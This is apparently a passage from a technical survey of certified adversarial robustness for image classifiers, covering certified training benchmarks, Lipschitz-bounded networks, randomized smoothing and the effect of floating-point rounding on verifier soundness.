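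They also corrected the handling of batch normalization. Some published programs used the current batch's statistics for the clean loss but running averages for the attack, so the network effectively changed in the middle of an update. It is hard to say how much each correction contributed. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, for example, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new library, and further tuning gave 93.80%.

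Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, objected that CTBench still compared single points. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a method may look worse only because someone tuned it for a different balance. For each method and benchmark they ran 300 trials with an automated search, and kept every configuration that no other beat on both measures. These configurations form a trade-off curve. The table shows clean and certified accuracy from the original publications, from CTBench, and from a comparable point on each curve:

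| Benchmark | Method | Published | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
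| | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, SABR led CROWN-IBP by 2.5 points of certified accuracy in the original publications, trailed it by about one point in CTBench, and led it by five points after the longer search.

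At 8/255, MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP in certified accuracy was 0.5 points. The lead shrank to 0.1 in CTBench and disappears on the trade-off curves, where all four methods contribute to the combined curve. Kaulen and colleagues describe the differences as modest, though the newer methods still have slightly better clean accuracy. The results are similar on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where six certified training methods in CTBench all succeeded on 9,180 of the 10,000 test digits and all failed on 452, so they disagreed on fewer than 4%. SortNet, a network with a built-in limit on how fast its output changes, reaches about 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the plateau near 35% is probably specific to this family of methods.

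At the smaller perturbation limits, SABR and MTL-IBP remain clearly ahead of IBP, but CROWN-IBP performs much better than its reputation suggested. Kaulen and colleagues report a gain of nearly 6 points in clean accuracy over the best earlier result at 2/255. The closest pair in their tables shows gains of 5.3 points in clean accuracy and 5.9 in certified accuracy. Part of the gain came from restoring a gradual shift from the clean loss to the verified loss, which later papers had dropped. Tuning may not account for all of it, because they also ran CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 without loss fusion, a shortcut CTBench had used that reduces the computation needed for training.

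All these figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test set, as is common in this field, so that their results would be comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search and chose the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images instead, every trade-off curve at 2/255 got worse, and so did nearly all of those at 8/255. The smaller training set could explain some of the drop, unless the final networks were also trained on the held-out images. Luck is another factor, because the search trained each configuration only once. When they retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, some turned out to be worse than others on both measures.

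### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have better clean accuracy than certified ones and can resist attacks better, but they are almost impossible to certify. Two 2026 papers try to transfer some of these strengths to certified networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a teacher with the same architecture as the student, which is trained with CC-IBP. This method closely resembles MTL-IBP but mixes class scores instead of losses. An added penalty keeps the student's features, the values just before its last layer, close to the teacher's even under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over six runs, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy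 rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the uncertainty.

On the first 500 test images, the verifier certified only 1.2% for one teacher at 2/255, compared with 64.4% for its student. Imitation therefore improves the student's accuracy, while the interval bounds make it certifiable.

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead matches the student's class probabilities on attacked images to the teacher's on clean ones, and adds the IBP loss. At 2/255 it reached 65.20% certified accuracy in a matched comparison, 5.4 points above De Palma's method, but both methods ran with settings chosen for AD-CERT. De Palma's published average is 64.43%, so most of the lead disappears when each method has its own settings and teacher.

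It is also unclear whether a teacher improves on a well-tuned baseline. On Tiny-ImageNet, AD-CERT reached 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 39.75% and 30.67% in the search by Kaulen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one of their SABR networks reached 81.96% and 64.11%, about the same as De Palma's average with a teacher. The figures from Kaulen and colleagues are single runs selected on the test set, so these comparisons don't show that distillation is useless. A fair test would give both approaches the same search.

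### The cost of the proofs

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier's time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. To prepare it, a leading verifier checked 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ended without an answer, and those took over 800 hours in total.

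Enough checks timed out to affect a ranking. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and 6.58% of its checks timed out, so its robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, and 14.33% of its checks timed out, so its robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be the more robust of the two. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of checks timed out, so the range of possible robust accuracy is much narrower.

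Longer verification time limits don't always change the conclusions. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds and obtained the same trade-off curves. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Variation between seeds

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* gives a reason to distrust small gains of any kind. Across ten MNIST networks trained with different seeds, certified accuracy at ε = 0.007 had a spread of 28.9 points, while clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The paper compares the 28.9-point spread with the largest gains in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which exceeds 9.85 points.

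This comparison is indirect, because the ten networks were not trained to be robust or easy to certify. The test also used only 100 pictures, at a value of ε where certified accuracy falls steeply. The average was 81.6% at ε = 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, a fall of about 30 points for each 0.001. A difference of one seventh in the distance that a verifier can certify is therefore enough to produce the reported spread. Clean accuracy varied so little partly because training stopped as soon as a network reached 99.4% on the test set.

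Networks with certified training vary much less between runs. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, over six runs, are between ±0.24 and ±0.50 points, which implies a standard deviation of about half a point or less. Seed variation is far too small to explain the lead of SABR and MTL-IBP over IBP at 2/255, but it could easily explain the 0.1-point differences between methods at 8/255.

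## Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing

A branch-and-bound verifier can take many minutes to prove that one prediction is robust. If a network has a known Lipschitz constant, a single forward pass gives a certificate, because the proof needs only that constant and the class scores.

### From a score margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores and L its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, so that a change δ moves the scores by a total distance of at most L‖δ‖. Let M be the right class's lead over the best wrong class. The lead shrinks fastest when the right score falls and the wrong one rises by equal amounts. Each can then contribute 1/√2 of the total movement, so the lead shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction is therefore safe within the radius

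$$R = \frac{M}{L\sqrt2}$$

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the lead is 0.4 and the radius is 0.28. Tests of these networks usually limit perturbations to a size of 36/255, or about 0.14, so this image passes.

An ℓ2 limit of 36/255 is small. An attacker who spreads this change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each one by only 0.65/255. The usual ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by 8/255, for a total ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times as long. The certified accuracies below are therefore not comparable with the 35% that interval methods reach at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

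### Why an ordinary network gets no useful radius

For a linear layer, the Lipschitz constant is the most that the layer can stretch any input, which is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. ReLU has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is usually very loose. Suppose a layer triples one value and divides another by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Together the two layers leave the input unchanged, so their true combined constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 9. For ten such pairs, the product is about 3.5 billion, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor.

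A better estimate of L would not rescue an ordinary network. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. A normally trained ResNet-56 gives the right class a lead of 10.2, but the lead vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. Its L must then be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 103, and no valid certificate for this picture can exceed 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies the same picture to about 0.24, for which it needs a lead of only 0.34. (Measuring steepness by gradient search, as Yang and colleagues did, gives a lower limit on the constant, and a certificate needs an upper one.)

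### Layers and activations that preserve distance

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. In a chain of orthogonal layers, the product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore exactly 1, and this bound on the chain's Lipschitz constant does not loosen as layers are added.

Adding a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss brings a layer's weights close to orthogonal. To make them exactly orthogonal, one can train an unrestricted matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights. In two dimensions this matrix is a rotation, and its angle is learned by gradient descent. Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because their filters overlap, so some methods apply the construction in the frequency domain, where a convolution becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose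 Lipschitz Networks*, instead rescale the weights so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and find that training leaves them nearly orthogonal.

The activation function matters more in Lipschitz-bounded networks than in ordinary ones. ReLU maps both (3, −2) and (3, −5) to (3, 0), which erases the distance of 3 between them, and later layers are not allowed to stretch the values to compensate. GroupSort sorts the values within small groups, usually pairs. These two inputs are already in descending order, so they stay 3 apart.

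The absolute value function shows what a ReLU network loses when each layer's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1. The network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both linear layers in this construction have a Lipschitz constant of √2. Scaling each constant down to 1 leaves |x|/2, which halves every margin. A skip connection solves the problem, since x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x| exactly and never increases distances. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that GroupSort networks, and ReLU networks with skip connections, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but nobody has proved this for functions that output a vector of class scores.

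### Losses that ask for a margin

A network can have L = 1 and still give almost every picture a radius near zero, unless training pushes the leads up. The hinge loss, max(L√2·ε − M, 0), asks for exactly the lead that certifies a radius of ε and is zero once the picture has it. A smoother alternative is cross-entropy with two adjustments: it subtracts an offset m from the right class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t. For two classes this is

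$$t\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{-(M-m)/t}\big)$$

The slope of the loss shows how hard training still pushes to widen a given lead. With m = 0.2, the lead that certifies 36/255 when L = 1, the slopes are:

| Loss | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t = 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| t = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| t = 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

At low temperatures the loss approaches the hinge loss, whereas at high temperatures it keeps increasing margins that are already large enough for radius ε. This raises certified accuracy at larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. As with an adversarially trained network, how well a 1-Lipschitz network appears to perform therefore depends on the radius it was tuned for.

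GloRo, another training method, adds an extra class that means "abstain". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus L√2·ε, so the top class beats it exactly when the picture is certifiable at ε. Suppose L√2·ε is 0.2. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the extra class scores 0.7 and the network keeps its label. If the runner-up had 0.8, the extra class would score 1.0 and the network would abstain. GloRo estimates L from the current weights during training, so training can also make pictures certifiable by lowering L. The published program has a numerical fault that matters in deployment.

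### Which layer is best?

Papers that propose a new 1-Lipschitz layer often test it in a larger network with longer training. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) gave seven layers the same architecture, loss and optimizer, and the same 24 hours of training on one GPU. They tried four network sizes and chose the learning rate and weight decay for each on held-out training images. The table shows each layer's best certified result on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, beside earlier published figures listed by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) in *LipNeXt*.

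| Layer | Published certified accuracy | Parameters | Matched clean accuracy | Matched certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 62.6% | 27 million | 76.9% | 66.3% |
| CPL | 64.4% | 236 million | 76.8% | 65.2% |
| LOT | 64.3% | 18 million | 76.6% | 64.6% |
| SLL | 64.8% | 236 million | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| AOL | 64.0% | 136 million | 73.7% | 61.5% |
| BCOP | not listed | not listed | 74.6% | 61.5% |
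| Cayley | 61.4% | 21 million | 74.2% | 61.1% |

SOC rises from fifth of six in the published results to first in the matched test, and SLL loses its lead. Part of AOL's drop may come from the choice of radius. Its published network certified 49.0% of images at a radius of 108/255, against 36.0% for SOC, which suggests that AOL was tuned for larger changes than the matched test uses.

Prach and colleagues conclude that layers with built-in skip connections (SOC, CPL and SLL) generally do better, but the evidence is suggestive at best. LOT has no skip connection and beats SLL on three datasets, though it does start training close to the identity. SOC also does worse than CPL, BCOP and AOL on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. The second-largest networks usually did best, because the largest got through fewer epochs within the time limit.

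### Where a recipe's gains came from

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* takes the opposite approach and combines whatever helps. Its starting point, a GloRo-trained network called LiResNet, had 82.1% clean and 70.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The final network had 87.0% and 78.1%. The certified gain came in these steps:

| Change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting network | 70.0% |
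| Eight extra fully connected layers | 73.4% |
| Orthogonal weights in the layers before them | 74.5% |
| Orthogonal weights and skip connections in the eight layers | 75.6% |
| Better generated images, and more of them per batch | 78.1% |

Simply adding capacity gave the largest single gain. An ordinary network would probably overfit with so many fully connected parameters, but a 1-Lipschitz network tends to underfit.

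The new layer in this recipe makes weights orthogonal by Cholesky decomposition. In a test that changed only the eight layers, it matched the older matrix exponential at 78.1% certified accuracy, while ordinary layers with GloRo's control of L reached 77.0% and AOL 75.4%. It is also faster than the exponential, taking 32 seconds per epoch instead of 51. Generated images matter far more than any of these choices. Without them, the final network certified only 69.2%, less than the starting network, which was already trained with some generated images.

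### LipNeXt and the problem with attention

LipNeXt reduces the computation needed to train orthogonal networks enough to scale them up. Its optimizer multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation at every step, so the matrix stays orthogonal without being recomputed from unconstrained parameters. When the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential series approximate the rotation accurately enough, and LipNeXt removes the accumulated error once per epoch.

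LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on one channel, with wrapped image edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry of +1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the channel. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

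The comparison below is with BRONet, the strongest earlier network of this type:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
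| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

At nearly equal size, LipNeXt leads by only 0.6 points at 36/255, a gap that a different random seed could produce. Its lead at 108/255 is more convincing. The older AOL and SLL networks do even better at that radius without generated images (49.0% and 47.1%), but their clean accuracy is about ten points lower.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% when trained with generated images. Size probably explains much of the difference. But LipNeXt's design partly made that size practical, since its 1-billion-parameter version trained faster per epoch than BRONet on the same hardware.

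LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer averages its inputs with weights that themselves depend on products of the inputs. Take three one-number inputs, 0, c and −c, and weight them by the softmax of their products with the first input. The first output is zero, since all three weights are equal. If the first input rises slightly, the weights tilt toward c, and the output rises at a rate of

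$$\frac{2c^2+1}{3}$$

This is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, so no single L covers all inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so the constant is finite on images, but it can still be far too large to certify anything. Researchers have built attention layers with bounded constants, for example by replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

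### A vote under random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by putting no conditions on the network. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, lets the network classify each copy, and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no ℓ2 change shorter than

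$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the outcome. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the inverse-normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof for two classes looks for the network that would suffer most from a given change δ while still voting 90% for the right label at the original picture. This worst network turns out to be linear, with a boundary at right angles to δ. Its vote after the change is

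$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

For the worst-case network, a change of ℓ2 length 0.3 lowers the vote from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the label can flip. Such a network is possible, so we cannot prove a larger radius from the vote alone.

Randomized smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. For any base network, the inverse-normal value of each class's vote share changes at a rate of at most 1/σ. The difference between two classes' values therefore changes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the top class's lead in these values by 2/σ gives the same radius.

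### What the votes cost

Nobody can calculate the votes exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability with 99.9% confidence. The certificate for each picture therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 90,000 copies get the right label, the radius in the example falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. If only 900 of 1,000 copies did, it would fall to about 0.56.

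Certifying took 15 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 110 on ImageNet. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would take two months on one processor, and Cohen and colleagues tested 500. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, although the method then abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures. An attacker can also make the method abstain by using a change slightly smaller than the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie.

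The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on their share of the vote is 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies the cap is 2.5σ. More noise raises the cap but makes pictures harder to recognize. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 60.2% of pictures at radius 0.25 and none at radius 1. With σ = 0.5, it certified 54.1% and 23.2% at the same radii.

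Dhar and colleagues propose HyCAS, which combines noise with Lipschitz-bounded layers, and report 70.1% at radius 0.25. They show that each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and claim the same bound for a stack of blocks, but the product rule only gives a bound of 4 for two blocks and 1,024 for ten. Any certificate that relies on the stack bound needs a better proof.

### Training the network behind the vote

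The radius formula holds for any base network, but a network that has seen only clean pictures votes badly. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on noisy pictures. Later methods kept the certificate and changed the training. SmoothAdv trains against attacks on the smoothed classifier, and diffusion denoising cleans each noisy copy before classification. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* compares such methods with its own Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 (clean accuracy first, certified accuracy second):

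| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, trained on noise | 75.0 / 61.0 | 75.0 / 43.0 | 66.0 / 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 75.6 / 67.4 | 75.6 / 57.6 | 57.4 / 38.3 |
| SmoothAdv, stronger version | 84.3 / 74.9 | 80.1 / 63.4 | 62.2 / 39.6 |
| Diffusion denoising | 91.2 / 79.3 | 91.2 / 65.5 | 81.5 / 35.5 |
| Lipschitz network | 87.0 / 69.5 | 74.3 / 52.2 | 68.1 / 35.1 |

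At radius 0.5, better preparation of the base network adds more than 20 points without changing the theorem. The Lipschitz network beats the original smoothing method at every radius but trails the best later smoothing methods. The methods also differ in architecture and training data, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the type of certificate.

The gap is wider on ImageNet. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 had 57% clean and 37% certified accuracy on 500 images in 2019. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained for the same radius, has 41.0% and 22.4%. Its guarantee is deterministic and needs one forward pass instead of 100,000, but its certified accuracy is currently about 15 points lower.

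### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

Changing all d input values by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives this as the ℓ∞ certificate for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 radius of 0.64 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about 3/255. To reach 8/255 with σ = 0.5, the winning class would need more than 99.97% of the votes. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, but Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.

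Other kinds of noise don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that noise drawn independently for each input value can hardly improve on the Gaussian's dependence on d. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that if a noise distribution works with all base networks, its standard deviation must grow at least in proportion to ε√d for 99% of the values. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually hides the content of the image.

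Higher resolution does not necessarily shrink the certified ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of a picture stay recognizable under more noise. If doubling the height and width adds no new detail, a network can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise's standard deviation, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can both double. The ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which also doubles, so it stays the same.

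The same reasoning applies to a bound in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which limits even the ℓ2 radius and contains a factor of 5/√d. The other factor is roughly the length of the noise, which grows as σ√d for Gaussian noise. The √d terms cancel, leaving a cap of about 5σ in any dimension, which is looser than the 3.8σ cap that 100,000 samples already impose.

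## Certificates in deployed systems

A certificate can fail in deployment because the running program rounds its results and may add numbers in a different order from the verifier. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a program that works from left to right in single precision, the usual 32-bit number format for neural networks, gets 0. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25, so the program rounds it to 2²⁴. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1, as does single precision if the program subtracts before it adds.

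Each layer of a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch.

### False certificates at the edge

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can make a certificate false. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is designed either to prove robustness or to return a counterexample. From each dataset they took 32 certified test images and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to causing an error, and added random noise of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to make the network misclassify the image.

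They tried this with five programs for computing convolutions, all available in PyTorch. In 82 of 320 combinations of picture and program, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. A fast method called Winograd convolution, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary pictures, because Jia and Rinard had tuned the brightness to within about 10⁻⁷ of the point where the proof fails. A verifier with looser bounds also leaves some margin for error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST digits but none of the dimmed ones. Despite this margin, Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's certificate was false under all five programs.

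### Soundness in theory and in practice

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its positive verdicts are always true of the network computed with real numbers, and practically sound if they are always true of the program that runs.

Interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, can fail to get both if it performs operations in a different order from the deployed program. In single precision, evaluating 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right is exact at every step, so the interval contains only the number 2. A deployed program that starts with 2²⁴ loses both ones to rounding and returns 0. If the interval calculation had followed the program's order, it would have given the range from 0 to 4, which contains both answers.

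Interval arithmetic always covers the exact result, but it can miss the program's result if the verifier and the program add numbers in different orders. A verifier could search for the order that gives the lowest result and use that. Szász and colleagues proved that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and they suspect that the search is NP-hard.

A test of real verifiers used altered versions of an MNIST network, in which a hidden component changes the prediction depending on the precision or order of the additions. One version had 0.11% accuracy when PyTorch ran it on a GPU one image at a time, and 98.11% in batches of ten.

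They then ran eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten configurations on 100 test digits. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the digits.

| Altered network | Configurations that detected the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reacts to precision | 0 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, harder | 4 of 10 |
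| Reacts to order, hardest | 0 of 10 |

DeepPoly, DeepZ and their two refinements produced the four successes on the harder network, and Szász and colleagues attribute these successes to luck. The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried, so it is only potentially dangerous. The network that reacts to precision did misbehave, with 0.11% accuracy at the wrong precision. Such networks matter most to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted source because a verifier has approved it.

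### A mistake in a certifier

A certifier can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two in the published code for GloRo, which trains networks to certify themselves using a Lipschitz constant. They found the mistakes while writing their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a proof of correctness along with the program.

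GloRo's program estimates how far each layer can stretch its input. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights, dividing by the vector's length each time to keep the numbers manageable. To avoid dividing by zero, the program first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. This makes no difference with ordinary weights, but with very small weights the added 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length, and the estimate is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the program returned about 0.94 × 10⁻⁵. Smaller weights can make the error much larger.

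Tobler and colleagues took an ordinarily trained MNIST network and rescaled two of its layers without changing its predictions. GloRo's program then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified digits.

The other mistake made the program certify any picture whose class scores are all equal, although such a picture lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues also found a true rounding problem: extremely small weights make the Lipschitz constant round to zero, which yields a certificate for every radius.

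None of this seems to have distorted results for ordinary networks much. On three networks trained with GloRo's method, the share of pictures that the verified certifier approved was at most 0.3 percentage points below the share that GloRo's program approved. Part of that difference may come from the verified certifier's slightly looser bounds rather than false certificates.

The verified certifier uses exact fractions, which take a lot of computation. Calculating the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, though each image then took only about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network had just 57.7% clean accuracy. The proof also treats the classifier itself as if it ran in real arithmetic.

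### What it costs to allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, extended the method to classifiers that round. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, since two almost identical inputs can still produce outputs a whole rounding step apart. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and subtracts separate allowances for rounding:

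$$M - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0$$

Here M is the lead of the top class over another class in the running program, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that lead in real arithmetic. E_centre bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original picture, and E_ball bounds it at every picture within distance ε. The proof converts the program's lead at the original picture to real arithmetic, uses L to bound the lead at the changed picture, and then converts back to the program's arithmetic, so it must allow for rounding error twice. If M = 0.50 and Lε = 0.42, real arithmetic leaves a margin of 0.08. Rounding bounds of 0.03 and 0.04 total 0.07, which still permits a certificate, but two bounds of 0.05 total 0.10, which exceeds the margin.

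The allowances come from a standard error bound that holds for every order of addition. In 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, the absolute values sum to about 2²⁵, and each of the three additions can have a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, so any order gives a result within about 6 of the correct answer, 2. The range from −4 to 8 is wide, but it includes the 0 that interval arithmetic missed, and computing it doesn't require a search for the worst order.

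Murray applied the method to the three networks from Tobler and colleagues. Separately, Murray searched for false certificates from the real-arithmetic method, both for these networks and for versions altered to enlarge their rounding errors:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Certified, real arithmetic | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Certified, allowing for rounding | 95.50% | 82.16% | 18.90% |
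| The same, with extra measurements | 95.65% | 82.98% | 32.95% |
| False certificates found, original network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False certificates found, altered network | 24 | 204 | 370 |

Between 0.25% and 7.9% of all certificates for the altered networks were false. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% clean accuracy, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the alteration. Murray's method did not certify any picture for the altered networks at these radii.

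For the original networks, Murray could construct false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. The search could have missed false certificates at the standard radii, but rounding probably causes negligible error in published certified accuracies for ordinary single-precision networks of this kind.

Most of the 27 points lost on CIFAR-10 were probably lost because the bound is conservative. The allowances for rounding grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for handwritten characters. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since a network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 points on the characters. The extra measurements from running the same network in double precision before deployment recover about half of the lost points.

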